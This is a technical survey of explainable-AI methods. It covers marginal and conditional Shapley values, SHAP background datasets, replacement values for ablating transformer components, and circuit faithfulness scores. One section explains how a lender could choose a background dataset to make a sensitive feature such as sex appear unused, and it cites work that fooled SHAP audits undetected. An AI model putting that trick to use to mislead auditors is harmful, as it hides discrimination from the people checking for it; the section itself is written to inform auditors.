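Computing the Shapley values requires the average output for each of the four subsets of known features. In both versions, this average is 0 when neither feature is known and 2 when x₁ is known, with or without x₂. The versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. The marginal version draws x₁ without regard to x₂, so the average output is 0. The conditional version draws x₁ given that x₂ = 2, which makes high values of x₁ more likely. For standard normal features, the expected value of x₁ is the correlation times the value of x₂, so the average output is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

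| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

With two features there are two possible orders, and each counts for half.

Marginal version:

- x₁: ½ × [(2 − 0) + (2 − 0)] = 2
- x₂: ½ × [(0 − 0) + (2 − 2)] = 0

Conditional version:

- x₁: ½ × [(2 − 0) + (2 − 1.6)] = 1.2
- x₂: ½ × [(1.6 − 0) + (2 − 2)] = 0.8

Both pairs add up to 2, but the conditional version gives 40% of the credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. For any correlation r, it gives x₂ a contribution of r × x₂ / 2 and x₁ the rest. The two versions agree at r = 0. At r = 1, the conditional version gives each feature 1 for this input, while the other version gives x₁ the full 2. The conditional result can look stranger at other points, such as (0, 2), where the output is average but x₁ gets −0.8 and x₂ gets 0.8.

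This does not break the dummy condition. In the conditional game v, x₂ adds 1.6 to the empty group, so it is a dummy only in f, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### The objection to crediting unused features

The dispute grew out of SHAP, the most popular software for Shapley values. The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined v by the conditional version, but its general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, assumed that the features were independent and so in practice computed the marginal version. Aas and colleagues treated this as an inaccuracy and built better estimates of the conditional averages. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, concluded that the software was right to compute the marginal version and that the conditional definition was wrong.

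Sundararajan and Najmi worry that the conditional version of Shapley values could mislead fairness audits. If a bank removed a sensitive feature from its model, the conditional version might still give that feature a large contribution, making it look as if the model still used it. They found the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes. The model used three of the ten features in the data (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but the conditional version also gave credit to the other seven.

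They also found that conditional values can be very fragile. The most direct way to compute them is to average the model's outputs for training examples that match the input on the known features. With precise measurements, there may be no match except the input itself. Whichever feature comes first in an ordering then identifies the input and gets all the credit, so averaging over the orderings gives every feature the same contribution, whatever the model does. Including near matches helps, but the results then depend on how near a match must be.

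Janzing and colleagues base their objection on causation. They distinguish a fact about a person, such as their real income, from the number in a program's income field, which anyone can change without changing the person. To learn how the field affects the output, a researcher should set it to the chosen value and leave the other fields with their usual distribution, as the marginal version does. Conditioning on the field is more like observing that someone has a high income. That also gives information about their likely debts, so income gets some of the credit for the effect of debts on the output. The argument requires no knowledge of how income and debts affect each other in the real world, because the program's inputs always cause its output.

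Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, in which the marginal version came much closer to the correct contributions. But they defined the correct contribution as the slope times the distance from the average, which is the marginal answer. Aas and colleagues instead treat the conditional values as the true ones, and in their comparisons Kernel SHAP can be badly wrong. These experiments show how much the two versions differ but can't settle which is preferable.

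### The objection to impossible inputs

According to Aas and colleagues, v(S) should be the best guess of the model's output for someone who knows only the features in S. If the best guess is the one with the smallest expected squared error, it is the conditional average of the output given those features. In the worked example, someone who knows only that x₂ = 2 should guess 1.6 rather than 0, because a guess of 0 ignores the value of x₂.

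Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object to the inputs that the marginal version creates. It combines feature values from different people, so it may run the model on off-distribution inputs, such as a six-year-old with a pension.

One test of how much the choice of reference distribution matters used an artificial task with a known answer. Each data point had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value that was either 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value from the rest. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should rank those five features highest. The marginal version failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. It failed because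 it mixes features from different points, which breaks their agreement and turns ordinary points into artificial outliers. The conditional version made far fewer errors, but the calculation had access to the exact conditional distributions, which are never available for real data.

Frye and colleagues also answer the objection about unused features. Suppose the other features in a dataset determine a person's sex exactly. A developer can then replace the sex field in the model with a formula that reconstructs it. The new model doesn't use the field, but it makes the same predictions for every real person and so has the same bias. The marginal contribution of sex falls to zero, while the conditional contribution stays the same.

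The team showed that something close to this can happen with real data. They trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex field. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The average marginal contribution of sex across the dataset dropped to zero, but the conditional version gave similar explanations for both networks.

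A supporter of the marginal version can reply that the two networks are different programs, because changing only the sex field changes the output of one and not the other. On this view, bias through other features is a real problem that needs a different test. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* calls this the "indirect influence" debate and finds serious problems with both versions. The conditional version requires an extra model of how the features are related, and the marginal version runs the original model on off-distribution inputs.

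### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version is right in general. The marginal version is "true to the model" because it describes what a particular model does with its inputs. The conditional version is "true to the data" because it also reflects how the features are related in the world. They support this with one experiment for each version.

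In the first experiment, they trained a model on records from a lending website to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their Shapley values and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost inevitable because the model was linear on the scale they used, and setting a feature to its average changes a linear model's output by exactly the size of the feature's marginal Shapley value. The experiment also assumes that an applicant can change one entry without affecting the others, which is often unrealistic for income and debts.

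The second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The researchers first fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did, because it gave some credit to genes the model had left out. The marginal ranking worked about as well when the researchers instead fitted an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

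Conditional values also depend on which features the analyst includes. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation, but not to the model, it received credit and the other features received less. They consider this useful because it can show that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers left out. But crediting a feature the model doesn't use would mislead an applicant who asks which entries on a form affected the decision.

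The distinction between marginal and conditional Shapley values settles much of the dispute, provided that readers know which version they have. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every paper with Shapley values name its value function. Both versions still have a practical weakness. Marginal values are true to the model, but they depend partly on its behavior on inputs where nobody needs it to work. How true a conditional value is to the data depends on how accurately the conditional distribution is estimated.

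### Attempts to combine the two

Some researchers have tried to keep the advantages of both. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) bases attributions on what would happen if someone changed a feature in the real world and the change spread to other features. Each contribution then has a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. This requires at least partial knowledge of what causes what, which Janzing and colleagues did not need. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes separating the effect of the model from that of dependence between features. In the worked example, the two versions differ by a transfer of 0.8 from x₁ to x₂, and a reader who sees both sets of numbers can tell that correlation explains the difference.

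A newer method, presented in *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026), uses the rules of the source database to remove only the combinations that are strictly impossible. In the paper's example, a bank rejects a 35-year-old whose record contains both an age and a life stage. Kernel SHAP ranks life stage as the main driver of the prediction, partly because it runs the model on 35-year-olds labelled "older". Age determines life stage in this database, and when the newer method enforces that rule, life stage gets an attribution of zero and age ranks first.

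Lee and colleagues then built a test model whose output depended only on age for possible inputs, but on both age and life stage for impossible ones. Kernel SHAP broke the rule in 31.8% of the feature combinations it used, compared with 4.8% for a conditional method and 5.1% for one that keeps inputs close to the data. The conditional method's 4.8% reflects estimation error, since exact conditional distributions would never break the rule. RelShap never broke the rule and always ranked age first, which is expected because the test defines impossible inputs by the same rule RelShap enforces. RelShap doesn't exclude combinations that are possible but very unlikely, and it can infer false rules from small datasets.

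Conditional estimates are also improving. A model with M features has 2ᴹ groups of features, and nearly all of them need a separate conditional average. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) estimates these averages with the model TabPFN, which was trained on more than 100 million artificial tables and can make predictions for a new one without further training. TabPFN was the most accurate method in most of their tests, and in the rest it came close to the best method and ran much faster. Better estimates partly answer the complaint about sparse data, but they don't address whether an unused feature deserves credit.

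### The background dataset

Software usually can't average over a whole population, so it averages over a background dataset, a sample of rows that stands in for the reference distribution. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) states that the background distribution "defines the semantics of feature absence", so changing the background can change which quantity is computed.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much this matters in practice. They used four datasets and five types of model. For each test input, they kept the trained model fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a new background of 100 rows, a common size in SHAP's own tutorials. They then compared all ten pairs of runs. For a neural network called FT-Transformer, with Kernel SHAP and randomly chosen backgrounds, the results on three of the datasets were:

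| Dataset | Inputs explained | Pairs with a different top feature | Pairs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 49% |

In one extreme case from the German data, an applicant had a 94% predicted chance of being a bad credit risk. The main reasons were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, but savings, checking account and credit history in another. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs. The sizes of the contributions also changed little between runs, and most of the reordering probably happened because several features had similar contributions. An applicant who receives only a ranked list of reasons can't see that similarity.

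Larger backgrounds reduced the disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. Using every training row nearly eliminated the disagreement on the small diabetes dataset, but about one pair in ten still disagreed on German Credit. Some of the variation there came from the choice of feature groups, because the algorithm evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 possible groups of 16 features. The problem also persisted with the conditional version. In a separate test on the diabetes data, the top feature varied across five runs for 10.1% of patients with the conditional version and 13.9% with the marginal one.

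These results concern sampling error, where each run estimates the same quantity, but a clustered background changes the quantity itself. To save time, analysts often use the k-means algorithm to group the training data into clusters and keep one representative of each. Suppose a cluster contains the values −1, 0 and 1, its representative is 0, and the model is f = x². The average output over the three values is 2/3, but the output at the representative is 0. For the input x = 2, the contribution is therefore 4 − 2/3 ≈ 3.33 with the full data and 4 with the representative alone. Repeating the calculation with the representative gives 4 every time, so the analyst can't see the discrepancy from the results.

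Hwang and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Clustered backgrounds gave much more consistent results from run to run than random rows did, but those results were further from the ones obtained with the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data ones in 89% of comparisons with clustering and 6% with random rows. They therefore recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread. Repeated runs reveal sampling error, but detecting the effect of clustering would require a comparison with the full background.

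### Hiding a sensitive feature

A company that wants its model to look fair can exploit the choice of background. Suppose a lender's model computes a score as 2 × income − 3 if the applicant is a woman, and as 2 × income if the applicant is a man. A woman with an income of 4 gets a score of 5. The average income is 5 in each of three backgrounds:

| Background | Average score | Credit to income | Credit to sex | Total |
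|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half women, half men | 8.5 | −2 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Men only | 10 | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Women only | 7 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The model subtracts 3 points from her score in every case. If the background contains only women, replacing her sex with a value from the background changes nothing, so the contribution of sex is zero. The conditional version also gives zero, because learning that a person is a woman adds no information when everyone in the background is one.

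Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a baseline that matches a rejected applicant on features they can't change, such as age, so that the explanation covers only features they can change. This gives the applicant useful advice, but it isn't evidence that the model ignores age.

The selection can also be much subtler than leaving out all the men. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) showed on real datasets that a biased choice of background data could cut a sensitive feature's contribution by up to 90% without detection. An auditor is safer drawing the background independently from the full data than accepting one from the company under audit.

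## What replaces an ablated component

A researcher who ablates part of a model has to replace its output with something, because a transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out. The choice of replacement can make the same component look several times more or less important.

### The main replacement values

Let A(x) be the component's output on input x, and let M(x, a) be the model's output when the researcher overwrites the component's output with a and changes nothing else. In a normal run, a is A(x). The ablation loss gap is

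gap = average over the task's inputs of L(M(x, a), M(x, A(x)))

where L measures how far apart two outputs are. For language models, L is often the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The main types of ablation differ only in a:

| Ablation | Replacement value a |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | the average of A(x′) over the task's inputs x′ |
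| Resample | A(x′) for one input x′, drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is x with the relevant details changed |
| Gaussian noise | A(x) + ε, where ε is random noise from a normal distribution |
| Optimal | the constant a* that makes the gap as small as possible |

Li and Janson call zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation "total ablations" because the replacement contains no information about the particular input. The four methods differ in the value they insert.

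Zero ablation sends later layers an unusual signal unless the component's output is normally close to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) states that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state. Mean ablation keeps the part of the output that is the same for every input in the task, such as a signal that the text is in English, but the average may be a value that the component never produces. Resample ablation uses the component's actual output on a different input, which may contradict what the rest of the model has computed.

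Counterfactual ablation replaces only part of the information in a component's output. A standard test for language models, indirect object identification (IOI), uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". The counterfactual prompt has the same wording with different names. Swapping in a component's output from that prompt replaces information about the original names with information about the new ones, but keeps the information about sentence structure. The two prompts must line up word for word. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of". Inserting "not" after "is" moves every later word by one position, so the swap puts the output for "a" where the output for "city" should be.

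Adding Gaussian noise is also a partial ablation, because the original value is still part of the result. Weak noise leaves most of the information, while strong noise hides more of it but pushes the model further off-distribution. The term can be confusing because *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also uses a Gaussian replacement, but it replaces the whole value with a draw from a normal distribution with the component's usual mean and spread. That is a total ablation, because the replacement doesn't depend on the input.

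Optimal ablation leaves nothing about the individual input, but the constant can contain information about the task as a whole.

### Two toy cases

Suppose an activation is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and L is the squared error. In the first case, the later layers output the activation. In the second, they output its square. The last column of the table shows the first case with the activation shifted up by 5, to 4 or 6.

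| Replacement | Output is the activation | Output is its square | Activation is 4 or 6, output is the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Counterfactual (always the other value) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Gaussian noise (standard deviation 1) | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the output is the activation itself, replacing it with a constant a gives a gap equal to the activation's variance plus the squared distance between a and the mean. The variance is 1 in every column. Zero equals the mean in the first column but is 5 away from it in the last, where the gap is 1 + 25 = 26. Resampling gives a gap of 2 because it picks the right value half the time, with an error of 0, and the wrong value the other half, with an error of 4.

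The output in the second column is always 1, so the model performs equally well without distinguishing +1 from −1, and resampling correctly gives a gap of 0. Zero and mean ablation give a gap of 1 because they insert a 0, which the component never produces. Resampling is therefore exactly right here but overstates the loss in the other case, although the component behaves identically in both. The cases differ in how later layers use its output, which a researcher usually doesn't know in advance.

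Real models can resemble either the first column or the last. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the units most involved in various grammatical tasks and compared the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation. In models from the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral families, the correlation was at least 0.988, and mean activations were very close to zero. In GPT-2, whose mean activations are often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found little difference in Llama-3.1-8B, where ablating the five attention heads (components that move information between words) most important for school maths problems lowered performance by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. Evidence from GPT-2 against zero ablation may therefore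 not apply to newer models.

The mean is not the only plausible constant. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed a neuron's most common value, on the theory that neurons rest at a default level and move away from it when they detect something. In the toy cases, this would give gaps of 2, 0 and 2. They ablated a random half of the attention neurons in four models and measured accuracy, in per cent:

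| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | ViT (images) | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 80.3 | 73.0 |
| Most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 | 47.7 | 52.6 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resample (three versions for text) | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 | 39.3 | 16.1–24.8 |

Of the three constants, the most common value did best in the three text models, but the differences were small. Resampling did much worse, partly because the team drew the replacements from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels rather than from inputs like those in the test. With 90% of the neurons ablated in RoBERTa, however, zero was the best constant and the most common value was the worst.

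### Removing a signal or reversing it

Counterfactual and zero ablation also measure different quantities. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that, in an idealised model where components' contributions add up, swapping in a value from a second input measures the contrast between the two inputs, while zeroing measures the component's absolute level on one input. Neither effect limits the size of the other. With activations of 4 and 6, swapping changes the output by 2 and zeroing changes it by 4 or 6, but with −1 and +1, swapping changes it by 2 and zeroing by only 1.

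Two components that do the same job can look essential when one is replaced with its value from another prompt, but dispensable when one is set to zero. Suppose a model answers "yes" when the sum of two components is positive and "no" otherwise. Both components are −1 on one prompt and +3 on another, so the sums are −2 ("no") and 6 ("yes"). Copying either component from the second prompt into the first gives 3 − 1 = 2, which changes the answer to "yes". Zeroing either component on the first prompt gives −1, so the answer is still "no". *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared the two operations in a pretrained model and found a clear difference between their effects in all five cases tested.

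Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the methods on a common scale. They used pairs of statements that differ in one fact, so that one is true and the other false. For a statement x and its partner x′, let m be the midpoint between A(x) and A(x′). The dose of a replacement a is

λ = 2(m − a) / (A(x′) − A(x))

A dose of 1 leaves the component at its normal value, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements' values, and −1 gives it the partner's value. If the activation is 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones, zero ablation has a dose of −5 for a true statement and +5 for a false one. Both activations end up far below the normal value for false statements, so zero ablation sends a very strong "false" signal in both cases instead of removing the component's signal.

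Mean ablation is roughly neutral on average when the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but not necessarily for each pair. If the mean is 5 and a pair has activations of 5.3 and 5.1, the dose for the first statement is −2. Pairs with little contrast can get large doses because the dose formula divides by the contrast.

The dose matters because other components react to it. Researchers who ablate one component often see later ones appear to compensate, which they call self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, in which one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on true/false answers. They examined 81 individual directions (mostly single neurons) in later layers, and the contributions of 68 changed roughly linearly with the dose. Most of these already opposed the key neurons before any ablation. On this account,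 an ablation weakens the signal they oppose, so their opposition shrinks and the model seems to repair itself. The evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, but it suggests that an ablation loss gap partly reflects the size of the dose.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) proves that the effect of replacing a component's value includes interactions with the state of other components, and that these interactions scale with the distance between the original and replacement values. The interactions are negligible where the model is close to linear between the two values.

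### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide spoofing, the insertion of false information, into two kinds. The replacement may make the model treat the input x as a different input, or it may conflict with the model's other activations and produce a state unlike anything in training.

The first kind can occur even when every activation looks normal. Suppose a classifier receives one of two inputs equally often, always answers correctly with complete confidence, and relies on a single component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible model would give each answer a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from the original prediction would be ln 2, or about 0.69. But if a researcher inserts the component's value from the other input, the model receives false information and becomes completely confident in the wrong answer, so the divergence is infinite.

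The activations in one layer of a network nearly determine one another, so replacing almost any of them creates a combination that has never occurred in the model. Li and Janson count this as spoofing only if it affects later computation. In the second toy case, exchanging +1 for −1 is not spoofing because the later layers square the number, so the exchange has no effect.

A researcher could try to avoid spoofing by training the model to treat zero as "switched off". Dropout, which zeroes random components during training, does roughly this. But Li and Janson object that dropout changes the model under study and encourages it to spread each function over many components, which makes the components harder to study separately. Researchers can also keep the ablation and add a control. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) examines how much of an ablation's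 effect on an image model would result from any change of the same size in the same place.

### The smallest possible gap

Li and Janson propose looking for the replacement that does the least harm to the model's performance. They first ask how well the model could have done on the task without the component. They argue that if two replacements both remove all information about the input and one does more damage, the extra damage can't come from the missing information, so it must come from spoofing.

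No total ablation has a smaller gap than optimal ablation. To prove this, let g(a) be the gap when the replacement is always the constant a.

1. A total ablation draws its replacement from some distribution that does not depend on the input. Zero and mean ablation are the special case in which the draw always gives the same number.
2. Because of this independence, the method's gap is the average of g(a) over the values it draws.
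3. An average can't be lower than the smallest value of g, which is g(a*), the gap for optimal ablation.

In the first toy case, resampling draws +1 and −1 equally often. Both have g = 2, so the gap under resampling is 2. The best constant is 0, with g(0) = 1, so by Li and Janson's argument half of that gap is spoofing. When the activation is 4 or 6, the gap under zero ablation is 26, and by the same argument 25 of it is spoofing.

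The proof depends on step 1. Counterfactual ablation and Gaussian noise use replacements that depend on the input, so they can have smaller gaps. Replacing a value with itself would give a gap of zero. The proof also doesn't show that the remaining gap is due only to deletion. If the later layers respond to every possible value as strong evidence for some particular input, even the best constant will have a misleading effect, as Li and Janson acknowledge.

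Optimal ablation extends mean ablation. If the output is linear in the component and L is the squared error, the best constant is the mean, as in the first and last columns of the table. The best constant differs from the mean when later layers are nonlinear, as in the second column, where it is +1 or −1.

### Fitting the constant to GPT-2 small

There is no formula for a* in a real network, so Li and Janson find it by gradient descent. They start from the component's mean on the task and adjust only this constant, not the model's weights, to reduce the average KL divergence from the full model's predictions. In their tests of single components, they fitted a separate constant for each word position up to the length of the shortest prompt and one shared constant for all later positions. Gradient descent may not reach the best constant, in which case the measured gap is slightly larger than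 the smallest possible one.

They ablated all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the IOI task. (MLP blocks are the parts that process each word position separately.) They compared six methods, including a variant of mean ablation that averages over the counterfactual prompts:

| Ablation | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
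|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

If Li and Janson's argument is right, spoofing accounted for about two thirds of the median component's gap under mean ablation and nearly nine tenths under zero ablation. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matched that of counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson consider the best of the earlier methods where suitable prompt pairs exist. Optimal ablation came closest, at 0.907, and it does not need such pairs.

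The optimal and counterfactual gaps agree less closely in absolute terms. They were similar for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap was more than eight times larger than the average optimal gap, so the two methods must differ greatly on a few components. Spoofing would produce this pattern, because the counterfactual prompt contains other names and a component that carries names would insert the wrong ones. But the difference could also mean that fitted constants hide some of what those components do.

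Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found less benefit from optimal ablation in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They used different replacement values to select the connections in a model that matter for a task, and the selections based on optimal and mean ablation scored about the same. Counterfactual ablation did better, but the benchmark also used it for scoring, which gave it an advantage. The test was somewhat unfair to optimal ablation because the team fitted the constants before selecting connections, whereas Li and Janson fit them together with the selection. Fitting the constants also took too long on the larger models.

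### Gaussian noise in causal tracing

Gaussian noise is best known from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find out which parts of a language model recall facts. It takes three runs:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and record the probability of "Paris".
2. Add noise to the embeddings of the words "Eiffel Tower", with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. The probability of "Paris" falls.
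3. Keep the noise, but restore one component's output from the first run, and see how much of the probability returns.

In Li and Janson's version, the component's effect is the share of the lost probability that returns, averaged over many prompts:

effect = 1 − (p₁ − p₃) / (p₁ − p₂)

where the subscripts refer to the three runs. This reverses an ordinary ablation. As Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, corrupting one component in a clean run tests whether it is necessary, while restoring one in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient.

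Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with a fitted constant, the "optimal" replacement, in place of the noisy embeddings. They fitted it on 60% of the prompts and tested both methods on the rest. The average probability of the right answer was 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. The constant can lower the probability more than noise does because noise leaves some information about the subject.

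The constant showed more sharply where the model recalls the fact. For groups of five attention layers at the last word of the prompt, the effect peaked at 42.6% with the constant, for layers 30 to 34, and at 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the effect averaged 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

The peak is higher partly because Li and Janson chose the constant to make p₁ − p₃ as small as possible, and a smaller p₁ − p₃ means a larger effect. Testing on new prompts guards against overfitting but doesn't remove this advantage. The low effects in the middle layers are more convincing, since a method that inflated every effect would have raised them too.

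The choice of replacement also affected the evidence for Meng and colleagues' claim that MLP layers do important early processing at the last word piece of the subject. With noise, restoring groups of five MLP layers at that position alone had an effect of 19.3%, more than half of the 33.8% for restoring them at all subject positions. With the fitted constant, the effects were 11.1% and 35.2%, which suggests that the earlier word pieces matter more than the noise results implied.

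### Whether the best constant is the canonical choice

Li and Janson call optimal ablation canonical "in a certain sense" because it gives the only answer to their question about the best performance without the component. The smallest gap is unique, but the constant that achieves it may not be, since +1 and −1 are equally good in the second toy case. The researcher also has to choose the loss and the set of inputs that make up the task.

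The best constant can depend on the loss. Suppose an activation is +1 on 90% of inputs and −1 on the rest, and the model outputs it directly. The best constant is the mean, 0.8, under squared error, but 1 under absolute error.

The loss can also compare the ablated model's predictions with the correct answers instead of the full model's predictions. If a component makes predictions noisier without making them better or worse on average, it matters for reproducing the full model's predictions but not for doing the task. Li and Janson compare with the full model, partly because a loss based on correct answers could reward leaving out mechanisms that the model uses.

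The choice of inputs matters because a constant can encode the most common answer even if it contains nothing about the individual input. In the two-answer classifier, the best constant gives a gap of 0.69 when both answers are equally common, provided that some constant makes the model output 0.5 for each. If one answer is instead correct for 90% of inputs, the best constant makes the model give that answer a probability of 0.9, and the gap falls to about 0.33. The component computes the same thing on each input, but it looks about half as important because the answer is easier to guess.

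The lower gap is correct as a measure of how much the model relies on the component for information about each input, but misleading as a measure of everything the component contributes. A component whose output is 5 on every input of the task has an optimal gap of zero, even if the model would fail with any other value. Mean ablation also misses this constant contribution, much as integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to a feature at its baseline value.

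A more basic worry is that fitting the constants amounts to retraining the model. Li and Janson tested this by keeping only 400 to 500 randomly chosen connections out of about 32,000 in GPT-2 small and fitting constants for everything they cut. If the constants alone could produce the behaviour, random connections should do well. On the IOI task, the average loss was 2.72, compared with 0.18 for carefully chosen connections, so the constants were clearly not doing the task by themselves. But the names in IOI prompts vary, so there is no common answer for a constant to encode, and the result is weak evidence about tasks that have one.

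Fitted constants could also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson accept this possibility but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many spare mechanisms. Liu and Chen's experiments on unmodified models give some support to both the concern and this reply. Successful interventions rarely relied on neurons outside their usual range unless the search could not use the model's genuine mechanism.

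## How the replacement value changes conclusions about circuits

Researchers who study language models often look for a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one task. To test a proposed circuit, they ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's behaviour on the task remains. Even in GPT-2 small, this can mean inserting thousands of replacement values at once.

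### The faithfulness ratio

The test needs a score m for how well the model does the task. The usual choice is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a wrong one. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, this might be the score for "John" minus the score for "Mary". Faithfulness then compares three runs:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

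Here m(full) is the intact model's score, m(circuit) is the score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(empty) is the score with everything ablated. A result of 1 means the circuit scores as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

The ratio can also fall outside this range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in the small model Pythia-70M and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. A value far above 1 suggests that the omitted components pushed the model away from the right answer.

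In the formula, the reference point sets both the activations of the components outside the circuit and the score of the empty circuit.

The replacement value for components outside a circuit can change how faithful the circuit appears. Suppose the score is the product of two components, c × s, and the circuit contains only c. On one prompt both are 2, so the full model scores 4. Over the whole task, c averages 0 and s averages 1.5. The empty circuit scores 0 under both zero and mean ablation. Mean ablation sets s to 1.5, so the circuit scores 2 × 1.5 = 3 and its faithfulness is 75%. Zero ablation sets s to 0, so the circuit scores 0 and its faithfulness is 0%, even though s only amplifies the signal from c.

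To see the effect of the empty circuit, suppose instead that the score is c + s, with c = 3 and s = 1, and that both tests replace s with 0. The circuit then scores 3 out of 4 in each test. If c is replaced with its mean of 0, the empty circuit scores 0, and faithfulness is again 75%. If c is replaced with −3, its value on a counterfactual prompt with the opposite answer, the empty circuit scores −3. Faithfulness is then (3 + 3) / (4 + 3), or 86%, although the circuit's own score is the same.

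### What moves the 87% figure

Wang and colleagues mapped the best-known circuit, which performs the IOI task in GPT-2 small, and reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They calculated this as m(circuit) / m(full), which implicitly assumes that an empty circuit scores zero. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes to see how much the figure depended on the procedure.

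Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each attention head outside the circuit with its mean output on prompts that had the same wording but three unrelated names. They did this separately for each word position, so a head could stay active at one word and not at another. But they had described the circuit as a set of connections, and a head that stays active sends its output along all its connections, including those outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, the typical score rose to nearly 150%. They found this worrying because the stricter test matches the original claim more closely.

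Replacing heads with their outputs on single prompts, rather than with their mean outputs, systematically lowered the score. So did ablating at every word position instead of only the positions that the circuit leaves out.

The number of prompts used to compute the mean also mattered. Wang and colleagues used about seven for each sentence template, and the score kept rising as the number grew. This is probably because a mean over a few prompts still contains traces of their names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers, while a mean over many prompts only removes the information.

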